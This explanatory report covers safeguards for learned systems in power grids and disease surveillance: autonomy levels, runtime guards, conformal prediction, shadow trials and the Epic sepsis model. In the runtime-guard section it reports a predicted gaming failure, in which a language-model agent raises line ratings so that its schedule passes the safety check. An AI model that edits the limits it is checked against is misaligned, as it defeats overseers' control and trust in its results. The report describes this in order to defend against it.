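Buldyrev and colleagues proposed an influential theory of such failures in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published in 2010. Their model has two networks, for example power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. A station or computer also fails if it is cut off from the main part of its own network. If some stations fail, their computers fail too, which can cut off other computers and cause the stations paired with them to fail. The process repeats until nothing more fails.

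For two random networks with an average of *k* links per node, the share *P* of nodes that still work at the end satisfies

P = p (1 − e^(−kP))²

where *p* is the share of nodes that survive the initial failure. The bracket is the chance that a node is connected to the main part of its network, and the square appears because the node and its partner must both be connected. For a single network, the bracket has no square.

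With four links per node, a single network shrinks gradually and keeps a connected core until 75% of its nodes have failed. The coupled pair collapses once about 39% have failed. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to zero, so an operator watching the number of working nodes would get little warning.

In real grids, unlike in this model, overloads can spread to distant lines, and a connected part of the grid may still not get enough power. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) found only a mild correlation between measures based on connections alone and the size of simulated blackouts.

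In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of coupling by simulating the Polish grid with a communication network attached. They made 5% of the nodes fail at random and varied how many power nodes had a communication link. In Buldyrev's model, more links made the system more fragile. When they calculated the power flows and let a control centre use the links to relieve overloaded lines, more links made it more robust, even if communication nodes could fail when they lost power. In these power-flow simulations, coupling did harm only when every communication failure immediately shut down the power equipment it served.

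The two results are consistent because Buldyrev's model includes the harm that links can do but not their benefits. Analysts should therefore find out what equipment does when it loses a link. If the equipment keeps running on its last safe setting, the link probably makes the grid safer, but if it shuts down, the link is another way for a failure to spread.

However, Korkali and colleagues assume that the control centre chooses the best response to correct measurements. A learned controller with a blind spot could send harmful instructions over the same links. Their grid model also uses a simplified power-flow calculation that ignores voltage changes, so it could not have reproduced the Iberian blackout, in which cutting off customers made the failure worse.

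## Deciding what the system may do and enforcing the limit

The actions a learned system is allowed to take limit the damage its blind spots can cause. Operators can therefore reduce the harm from blind spots that testing missed by restricting those actions and running a second program to enforce the restrictions.

### Four levels of authority

At the lowest level of autonomy, a system displays an estimate and people decide what to do. At the next, it recommends an action, which happens only if someone approves. At the third, the action goes ahead after a set time unless someone vetoes it. At the highest, the system acts alone and people find out afterwards.

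Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels of autonomy after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the system's capability. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an agent that had learned to control a grid without human involvement but is used as an adviser. When a line is about to exceed its limit, the agent searches for actions that would relieve it, and the operator must confirm one before it is carried out.

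A system's official label can understate its authority. If scheduling software commits plants based on a load forecast unless an engineer objects, the forecasting system in effect acts unless vetoed, even though it looks like a display. The level should therefore describe the first real action that follows from a system's output, even if another program takes that action.

### Choosing a level

Whether a person can approve an action depends partly on how soon the harm would occur. If an overload will destroy a line in two seconds, nobody can approve the response in time, so it has to be automatic. With hours to spare, requiring approval does little harm, and waiting may bring better information. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes an operator who starts work at 7:00 and sees two forecast problems. One could occur at 8:30, and the only preventive action has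 to start within a couple of minutes. The operator can wait on the other, which could occur at 9:00 and has three possible remedies, and a new simulation at 8:00 shows that it has gone away.

Reversibility matters because correcting an error doesn't always undo its effects. A battery can switch from charging to discharging a minute later, but nobody can fully withdraw a public warning. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) allows agents at the third of its five levels to act without explicit approval only if people can undo the action or have a way to limit the damage.

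A task is safer to delegate when its errors show up at once than when they stay hidden, because people can correct an error before the system repeats it many times. Operators should also ask whether a simpler method would do. If a fixed rule provides nearly all of the benefit, they have little reason to accept the learned system's blind spots.

*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, also uses irreversibility and human reaction time as criteria, and adds the amount of information that a decision needs from different parts of the system. It keeps agents out of protective devices that act within milliseconds or seconds, where engineers need predictable behaviour that they can test. It would let agents prepare plans for rescheduling power plants during the day, with people approving the plans at checkpoints. Under the framework, operators should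 recheck an agent's level of autonomy whenever its tools or stored memory change, and raise that level only on evidence from rare conditions. No test results support the framework, but the requirement for evidence from rare conditions makes sense, because 10,000 hours of trouble-free operation in ordinary conditions show almost nothing about how an agent would perform in a hard frost.

The table applies the criteria to a grid controller and an outbreak scanner. The levels are illustrative judgements, not official limits.

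| Action | Time to harm | Can people undo it? | Would an error show? | Simpler method | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a battery by a few megawatts | Minutes | Yes | Yes, on the meter | Fixed charging rule | Act alone, within limits |
| Switch a line to relieve an overload | Minutes to an hour | Usually | Not always, since lost N-1 protection sets off no overload alarm | List of standard actions | Recommend |
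| Disconnect customers | Seconds to minutes | Only after harm | Yes | Fixed relay rules or an operator's order | Display |
| Ask a laboratory to test stored samples | Days | Yes | Yes, within days | Request by an analyst | Act unless vetoed |
| Warn the public | Days | Not fully | Perhaps after weeks | Officials' judgement after a test | Recommend |
| Discard a news article | Weeks | Yes, if the agency keeps a copy | No | Keyword filter | Act alone only if staff check samples |

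One system can therefore need several levels. Discarding an article, the last row, is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like an action, but its errors are the hardest in the table to notice.

If a system may act unless someone vetoes it, a person also has to watch closely enough to object in time. People often fail to do this after the system has made a long run of correct decisions.

### What nine security agencies advise

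In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance warns that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", meaning decisions about protecting people and property from physical harm, partly because these models can produce false information that looks plausible.

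The guidance is less strict about other kinds of control. It tells operators to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, but does not ban it. The NSA, the US intelligence agency that co-wrote the guidance, summarises this as including a human in critical decisions. The guidance also calls for ways to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual operation, and for thresholds that trigger the return. It advises operators to consider, before adopting AI, whether an established technology already meets their needs.

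The guidance gives no values for those thresholds. It also doesn't define whether a human in the loop must approve every action or only has a veto. It is unclear whether a load forecast that determines the reserve counts as a safety decision. In the guidance's fictional example, a company uses AI to predict generator failures, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The example's only requirements for errors are that false alarms be rare and detection reliable, and it gives no figure for either.

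Another gap is how long the fallback (the method that replaces the learned system) must last. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. These are the respondents' own estimates, and a drill might give a lower figure.

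The guidance is voluntary and covers little of disease surveillance, since an outbreak scanner controls no physical equipment. CISA (2026) and five partners followed in May with advice on adopting AI agents. Sheh and Stanley are planning a profile at NIST that would cover fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses functions gradually instead of stopping at once. The profile was still a concept note in April 2026.

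### How a runtime guard works

A runtime guard is a simpler, separately checked program that can block or replace a learned system's output. The classic design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Sha's later summary, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. One program sorts a list quickly, but nobody can prove it correct. Another is slow but proven correct. The fast program gets a time limit and may rearrange items but not change them. A checker then reads through the result once, which is far easier than sorting. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct.

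A controller is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether its command is the best one. Sha's guard therefore checks only for stability, rejecting any command that might make the system unstable and allowing all others. The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. Its complex normal flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the 747's older and simpler control laws, can handle.

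For a learned grid controller, a guard could work as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A trusted physical model calculates the power flows that would result.
3. The guard runs the N-1 check on those flows.
4. If the action passes, it goes ahead. If it fails, a simple controller takes over.

The three lines in the earlier example are each rated at 500 megawatts. The controller proposes raising imports into the city from 950 to 1,050 megawatts because distant power is cheap. Each line would carry 350 megawatts, but if one failed, the other two would carry 525 each, which exceeds their rating. The guard therefore rejects the proposal, and the simple controller leaves imports at 950.

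The check has to cover every intermediate step as well as the final arrangement. Suppose the controller wants to replace one of the three lines with a fourth. If it opens the old line before closing the new one, two lines briefly carry 475 megawatts each, and losing either would put 950 megawatts on the other. That intermediate step fails the N-1 check even though the final arrangement passes. Zhang and colleagues include this kind of failure among those they predict for AI agents on the grid.

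The guard must also keep the fallback able to take over. A learned battery controller might sell all its stored energy by five o'clock without breaking a limit, and the simple fallback controller would have none left at six. If the fallback needs 500 megawatts for two hours, the guard has to block any action that would leave less than 1,000 megawatt-hours in the battery.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested a guard on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, with a conventional controller as its fallback. The guard used a function *h* of the grid's condition, constructed so that the conventional controller can keep the voltage within limits whenever *h* is positive. At each step of 3.2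 milliseconds, the guard switched to the fallback if

ĥ − λ ≤ 0

where ĥ is the predicted value of *h* one step later under the proposed command, and λ is the largest error that the prediction could have. A separate condition switched control if any measurement came too close to its permitted range.

To test the guard, researchers replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average over 100 runs, the guard took over about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded the limit, when the voltage was 0.46% below it. They also searched for small input changes that would make the neural network choose a dangerous command, and the guard took over in time.

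In ordinary runs, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds, compared with 102 to 116 for the conventional controller. It never triggered the guard in these runs, so it kept its speed advantage with the guard in place. However, the test covered ten-second runs of a small grid with well-understood physics, and a national grid is much harder to model. The safety rule was also a voltage limit, not N-1.

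Sha lists three things that engineers must verify about such a design: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the guard or the fallback, the fallback runs on time, and it works correctly when it does. The first is especially important for language-model agents. When no schedule satisfies every limit, an agent might relax one, for example by raising each line's rating from 500 to 600 megawatts. If the guard reads the new rating, a flow of 1,200 megawatts passes the N-1 check. Zhang and colleagues point out that the violation disappears because the agent has changed the problem being checked. The guard therefore needs its own copy of the limits, which the agent must not be able to edit.

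### When the guard reads the same wrong forecast

In the earlier example, the forecast put the flow into the city at 950 megawatts, but the actual flow was 1,200. A learned controller using this forecast decides that a local power plant can stay off. The guard approves the decision because it applies a correct physical model and the right rule to the same wrong forecast.

A guard for live operation can use measured flows instead of the forecast. It would notice the error as the flow climbed past 1,000 megawatts, which may be too late to start the plant. A guard for the day-ahead schedule has no measurements of tomorrow. It can use a forecast from a different model with a different weather feed, or add a safety margin *m* to the forecast *F*. For *n* equal lines of rating *R*, the check becomes

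(F + m) / (n − 1) ≤ R

A margin of 250 megawatts would have covered this error, but it would limit the planned flow to 750 megawatts every day. If local power costs $20 more per megawatt-hour than imports (an invented figure), replacing 200 megawatts of imports adds $4,000 an hour. The operator needs a way to use a large margin only when the forecast is less reliable.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

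One way is to compare each new input with the training data. The simplest test checks whether every value lies within the range seen before, but it misses unusual combinations. A common measure that includes combinations is the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here *x* is the list of inputs, μ their averages in the training data, and Σ a table of how much each input varies and how strongly the inputs vary together. The distance is large when inputs that normally move together move apart.

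For example, the temperatures in two neighbouring towns might have a correlation of 0.95. If both readings are one standard deviation above average, *d* is about 1. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, *d* is about 6.3. Each reading is ordinary on its own, but together they suggest a broken thermometer or very strange weather. In either case, the guard can widen its margin or switch to the fallback.

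Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data in a neural network's internal representations, or compare the outputs of several models and treat disagreement as a warning. All of them can raise false alarms, because a model may handle an unfamiliar input well. They can also miss real failures. Comparing inputs will not reveal a concept shift such as the move to electric heating, and models trained on the same winters may agree on the wrong answer.

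### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction looks at past errors instead of inputs, and turns a single forecast into a range. It works with any forecasting model. The operator takes *n* past days that developers did not use to fit the model, measures how far the forecast was off on each, and sorts the errors by size. For a range that should miss a share α of the time, the half-width *q* is

q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error

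where the brackets mean rounding up. The range is the forecast plus or minus *q*.

With 99 past days and α = 10%, *q* is the 90th smallest error. If that is 1,600 megawatts, a forecast of 47,000 becomes a range of 45,400 to 48,600. The guarantee is

P(actual demand falls in the range) ≥ 1 − α

If tomorrow is the same kind of day as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is one of the 90 smallest. This proof works even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is inaccurate, since a poor model gets a wider range.

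It does require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 days is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If errors follow a bell curve and double in size after customers change their heating, a range built to contain 90% of outcomes will contain only 59%. The range is supposed to warn the operator of uncertainty, but it looks as narrow as before, so it doesn't show that the errors have grown.

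Even without any shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all days. A range that contains the outcome on 92% of ordinary days but only 25% of hard-frost days still reaches 90% overall if hard frosts make up 3% of days. In the three-line example, a margin taken from such a range might be 40 megawatts, and the guard would still approve the dangerous plan.

One repair gives more weight to past days that resemble tomorrow. It suits covariate shift but needs enough similar days. Because of the rounding in the formula, a 90% range requires at least nine, so an operator with records of only three hard frosts gets a range of unlimited width. That width correctly reflects the lack of data, and a guard should respond by switching to the fallback.

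Another repair, adaptive conformal inference, corrects the range as outcomes arrive. It replaces the fixed α with a value that changes daily:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range on day *t* and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of correction. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the range, and each hit raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row from a starting value of 0.10 make αₜ negative, and the range becomes unlimited for more than a week.

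This method has a guarantee that survives any shift. After *T* days, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

Over a year with these settings, that is 5.2 percentage points, so demand falls outside the range on at most 55 days, however it changes. Gibbs and Candès published the method in 2021 and tested it on stock-market volatility and US election-night counts. Its coverage stayed close to the target, while the coverage of an uncorrected range drifted away.

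The guarantee still doesn't control which days the misses fall on, so they could include every day of a cold spell. The range also widens only after it has missed, so a three-day storm may be over before the correction helps. The delay is worse in disease surveillance, because if confirmed counts arrive six weeks late, every correction is six weeks late too.

### Fallbacks that fail differently

A guard's usefulness depends on the fallback it switches to. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that several copies of a learned component give little protection because they share design faults, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. The nuclear industry reached the same view of ordinary software. According to *GURU* (2026), the industry's main worry about shared causes of failure in digital controls is a fault present in every identical copy, and its established defence is to use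 different designs.

A backup load forecast that uses a different algorithm may still fail when the main one does if both were trained on the same mild winters. A more independent fallback might start from the demand metered an hour ago, or take the highest demand on any comparable day since 1990, adjust it for growth, and add reserve. These methods are crude, but a crude method is reasonable for a few days a year if it errs towards too much capacity.

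Fallbacks also need coordination. If ten 100-megawatt batteries have the same guard and the same trigger, one odd voltage reading could stop them all at once and remove 1,000 megawatts from the grid, a common-mode failure created by the guards. Different thresholds, or a gradual return to a safe setting, would reduce this risk.

If the fallback is for people to do the system's work, operators should calculate how many hours that would take. At one minute per article, a scanner that reads 3,000 articles a day replaces 50 hours of human work. An agency with two analysts can't read that many, so it needs to prepare a shorter list of sources in advance.

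### The equivalent in disease surveillance

No physical model can calculate whether an outbreak alert is right. The closest substitute is to check the alert against independent evidence, such as laboratory results or wastewater data, and then have a person verify the facts before the agency acts publicly.

How the agency combines two sources matters a great deal. In the invented country from earlier, with 26 outbreaks in 26,000 district-weeks, the scanner detects 90% of outbreaks and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. A second source detects 80% and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the two fail independently.

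| Rule | Outbreaks found | False alerts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 23 | 520 |
| Alert if either source signals | 25 | 774 |
| Alert only if both signal | 19 | 5 |

Neither combined rule suits every action. An agency can let either source prompt a phone call to the district, which takes little effort and does no harm if the source is wrong, and require confirmation before it closes a school or names a town. In the six or seven outbreaks that only one source detects, that confirmation can come from a laboratory test following the call.

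If cases double every week, waiting two days for the test lets them grow by about 22% (2^(2/7) ≈ 1.22). That delay is usually acceptable before a measure that could ruin local businesses or make people ignore the next warning. If officials suspect poison in the water supply, where harm may come within hours, they may have to warn people before testing.

Under this arrangement, a guard checks only what the scanner proposes, so it can't catch an article the scanner wrongly discards. A grid guard largely avoids this gap. Clinics and laboratories therefore need a way to raise alerts without going through the scanner. An agency can also let the scanner move articles up the reading list but prevent it from removing any that come from trusted local sources, so that its errors delay those reports instead of hiding them.

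### The cost of false stops

Guards also block some safe actions. If a controller proposes 100,000 actions a year, 20 of them dangerous, a guard might stop 19 of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones, or about 1,000. At $4,000 per false stop, that would cost $4 million a year, so the guard pays for itself only if the dangerous actions it stops would have cost more than about $210,000 each on average. It is easily worth the cost for actions that could cause a blackout, but not for those that would only make a battery schedule slightly inefficient. The average is also hard to estimate when a few very large blackouts account for much of the damage, which is a reason to be stricter with actions that could start a cascade.

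Some of the drawbacks of guards come from their design. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a study of mobile robots, describes a trade-off between two types of guard. Safety filters, which adjust each command slightly, can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth between corrections. Simplex guards let the learned controller operate only in the region where engineers have proved that the fallback could recover, and a cautious proof makes that region small. The researchers propose preparing several fallback controllers and choosing among them as conditions change. Damare and colleagues reduce needless switching by returning control to the neural network only when the grid is likely to stay safe for several more steps.

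Staff may also be tempted to switch off a guard that often stops the system by mistake, and every stop transfers control to a method that can also fail. In another invented example, using a learned forecast leads to a shortage on 2 evenings a year, while using the older method leads to one on 5. The guard catches one of the forecast's two bad evenings, but it also switches to the older method on 20 evenings when the forecast would have been right.

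| Arrangement | Expected shortages a year |
|---|---|
| Older method only | 5 |
| Learned forecast, no guard | 2 |
| Guard, with a fallback that fails on half of the caught evenings | 1.8 |
| Guard, with a fallback that fails independently | 1.3 |

Under these assumptions, doing without the learned forecast would be the worst choice, causing three extra shortages a year. The guard helps, but when the fallback shares much of the forecast's blind spot, false stops cancel half of the guard's benefit. The operator would gain more from a better fallback than from a stricter guard. Even if the guard caught both bad evenings, a fallback that failed on half of them would leave the total at about 1.3 extra shortages a year.

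## Running a trial and watching for silent errors

The shortage rates in that comparison are invented. An operator can measure real ones only by running a system on live data, at first where its errors can do no harm and later with checks that find them quickly. Most of the published experience with this seems to come from hospitals.

### Four stages of release

A cautious release goes through four stages:

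1. In a shadow trial, the system runs on live data and staff record its outputs, but nobody acts on them.
2. In limited use, it informs a few decisions or serves one region, while the old method keeps running alongside.
3. In wider use, it becomes the main method, and staff maintain the old one as a fallback.
4. After every update, testers repeat their tests and a shorter shadow trial.

CISA and its partners would add an earlier step, in which operators test the system on dedicated test equipment and then on realistic equipment that isn't in production.

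A shadow trial can expose faults that a test on archived data misses. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network at a Toronto children's hospital that predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUC was 0.90. In a shadow trial on 523 kidneys in late 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it classed every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, but giving the model their age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84. They then retrained the model on both sets of data, and its AUC was 0.92 in a second shadow trial with new patients.

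In limited use, staff learn most from the days when the old and new methods disagree. Suppose two load forecasts differ by more than 1,000 megawatts on ten days, and the new one is closer on nine of them. If the two were equally good, this would happen only about 1% of the time. On the day itself, a disagreement shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec researched neural networks for five years before it began using them in production for load forecasting in October 2023, Verdict reports. During a heatwave in May 2024, the older of its two previous models wrongly forecast the usual drop in demand, and an operator had to intervene.

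The stages can take years. NESO's *Innovation in Action* says that the British grid operator's control room received the first operational version of a machine-learning solar forecast in December 2022. The best version had an average error of 233 megawatts, compared with 650 for the existing forecast. Almost three years later, pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) described the tool as newly deployed and said it was helping the control room decide how much reserve to buy.

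### How long a trial has to last

A one-year trial covers each season once, but it may not include a rare event. If a condition arises λ times a year on average, at random, the chance that a trial of *T* years includes it is

1 − e^(−λT)

A storm that comes once in five years on average has an 18% chance of occurring during a one-year trial. The trial would have to run for 15 years to raise that chance to 95%, and a single storm would still be weak evidence.

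Few operators will wait that long, but they can start using the system under some conditions before others. A grid operator might use a new forecast in ordinary weeks after a year's trial, but keep using the old one during hard frosts until replays, simulations and a few real frosts support a change. In disease surveillance, the trial also has to stay open until laboratories have confirmed the last cases.

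Even a long shadow trial can't show what happens once people act on the outputs. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can measure accuracy, speed and technical reliability, but can't establish that the software saves staff work or time. Some trials don't measure accuracy properly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published trials and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all the trials reported technical scores, but far fewer described checking the outputs against ground truth from the trial site.

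### The Epic sepsis model

The fullest public record of a machine-learning system in use concerns a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model regularly gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets.

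The model monitors individual patients rather than populations, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of an outbreak scanner. It is still the closest well-audited case, because one supplier's system runs at many sites, looks for a rare event, prompts people to act, and depends on a disputed ground truth. Outsiders also checked Google Flu Trends, but it only published estimates.

Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by outsiders on patients Epic had not used. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) summarises their results, which included an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold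 of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model detected 33% of the sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap between the two sets of results. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the CDC's and Medicare's, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis used an imprecise definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong.

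Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. The company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have detected fewer than 33% of the cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, since a later version trained on each hospital's own data did better.

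Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The model flagged these patients, about 7% of the sepsis cases, and they had not received timely antibiotics. For every such patient, roughly 38 hospital stays had an alert. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* points out that people often misread the 183 as the number of patients whom both the model and the doctors missed. The model missed 1,709 cases, and 1,030 of those patients still got timely antibiotics, which leaves 679 whom neither caught in time.

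One hospital's result doesn't show how well the model performs elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the first version. The researchers who found the highest AUC identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, while those who found the lowest counted only predictions made before treatment began, so different definitions of success probably explain part of the range.

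### More alerts from fewer patients

The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the model's patient population within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

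The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the model became worse. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and sent healthier patients home, which raises the share of patients with alerts but not their total number. The extra alerts must therefore have another cause, most likely that the remaining patients were sicker. Even if the alerts were as accurate as before, there could have been too many for the staff to handle. They could also have been a poor guide to care, because hospitals had designed their response to these alerts for bacterial infections.

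### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems over 227,091 hospital encounters. The second version sent the alerts, while the first kept calculating scores in the background, a shadow trial in reverse. With the threshold at each site set to detect 60% of cases, the results were:

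| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four sites | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, but the threshold that detected 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37 between sites. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore get far more false alarms, or far more misses, than it expected. The model's scores are also known to be unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model detected about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

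Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a shadow trial of the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham from March to August 2024. They evaluated the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases in 198,494 visits | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
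|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Disease surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The last column uses a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms. The model ranks patients best under the SEP-1 definition, but its alerts are right most often under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts more than twice as many cases. An agency testing an outbreak scanner also has to choose what counts as an outbreak, and should do so before the trial begins.

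None of these studies shows that the second version saves lives. One hospital study of the first version found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the alerts began, but Dutta and colleagues consider the study prone to bias, because staff who were more alert to sepsis may simply have diagnosed more mild cases.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Once a system is in service, staff can monitor its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Input monitoring compares incoming data with the training data, for example by checking the average temperature or the share of missing readings in each. Output monitoring tracks the forecasts or the number of alerts, and would have caught the surge in sepsis alerts. Outcome monitoring compares outputs with ground truth.

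Input and output monitoring are fast, but both can miss a concept shift such as the move to electric heating. A model's output f(x) depends only on its input *x*, so if the model and the distribution of inputs p(x) stay the same, the distribution of outputs does too, however much p(y|x) has changed. Only outcome monitoring, which here means comparing the outputs with metered demand, would reveal the error.

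Monitoring inputs can also produce too many alarms. If a program tests 200 inputs a day and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will get two false alarms a day on average. CISA's guidance suggests tracking outputs with statistical process control, which raises an alarm when a value falls outside its usual range. It also suggests logging every input and output with a timestamp so that staff can investigate errors later.

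The few recent field studies of drift detection come from medicine. In their shadow trial, Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week and detected no drift. With about 240 sepsis cases a week, chance alone could move the weekly AUC by nearly 0.03 in either direction, so the check would have detected a sudden collapse but could have missed a small decline. The trial also ended in August, before the winter respiratory infection season. Most suppliers of medical AI seem to plan no such checks. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after release.

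### Late and biased ground truth

Outcome monitoring depends on accurate records of what happened, and for disease those records are often late and incomplete. In the 2026 validation, for example, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If both the model and the clinicians missed a patient's sepsis, the case did not count as a miss.

A system in use can also change the data that staff judge it by. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that define a case of sepsis, which makes the alert look right. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, but the sites had already used the first version's alerts for years.

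The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses what happens when clinicians prevent the outcome a model predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment, and treatment prevents 60 of those illnesses. Only 20 flagged patients become ill, so the share of correct alerts appears to be 20% instead of 80%. A hospital that saw only this figure might switch off a useful system.

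*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a harmful system can keep scoring well on accuracy. For example, if doctors withhold a demanding treatment from patients who are predicted to do poorly, those patients will do worse and the prediction will look correct. A change in accuracy after release is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show whether the system is helping.

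Random sampling removes some of these biases, because the system no longer influences which cases get checked. If a health department tests 1,000 randomly chosen people and 20 are infected, the true share is probably between 1% and 3%. This works only for common infections. For a disease that affects one person in 100,000, the department would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

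Staff can also read a random sample of the articles that an outbreak scanner discards. They can check more of those that the scanner nearly passed on, as long as they weight the results. Suppose the scanner discards 20,000 articles a week. Staff read 100 of the 1,000 closest to the cut-off and find five real reports, each of which stands for 10 articles. They also read 100 of the other 19,000 and find one, which stands for 190. The estimate is

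5 × 10 + 1 × 190 = 240 missed reports

Most of the estimate depends on one article, so it is very uncertain. But if staff had checked only the articles near the cut-off, they would have estimated 50.

### A weekly audit

How fast an audit finds a problem depends on the number of confirmed cases. In this invented example, a health agency draws ten laboratory-confirmed cases at random each week and checks whether its learned system had flagged them. The system normally misses 10% of cases, and four or more misses in a week raise an alarm. For a miss rate of *m*, the chance of an alarm in any week is

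P = Σ C(10, k) mᵏ (1 − m)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 4 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of ten. The average wait for an alarm is 1/P weeks. At the normal miss rate of 10%, P is 1.3%, so there is a false alarm about every 78 weeks. If the miss rate rises to 40%, P is 62% and the alarm comes after 1.6 weeks on average.

The delay in confirming cases adds to this. If laboratories take six weeks, the agency learns of the problem after about 7.6 weeks. Faster laboratory tests would shorten that time, but more audit staff would hardly help.

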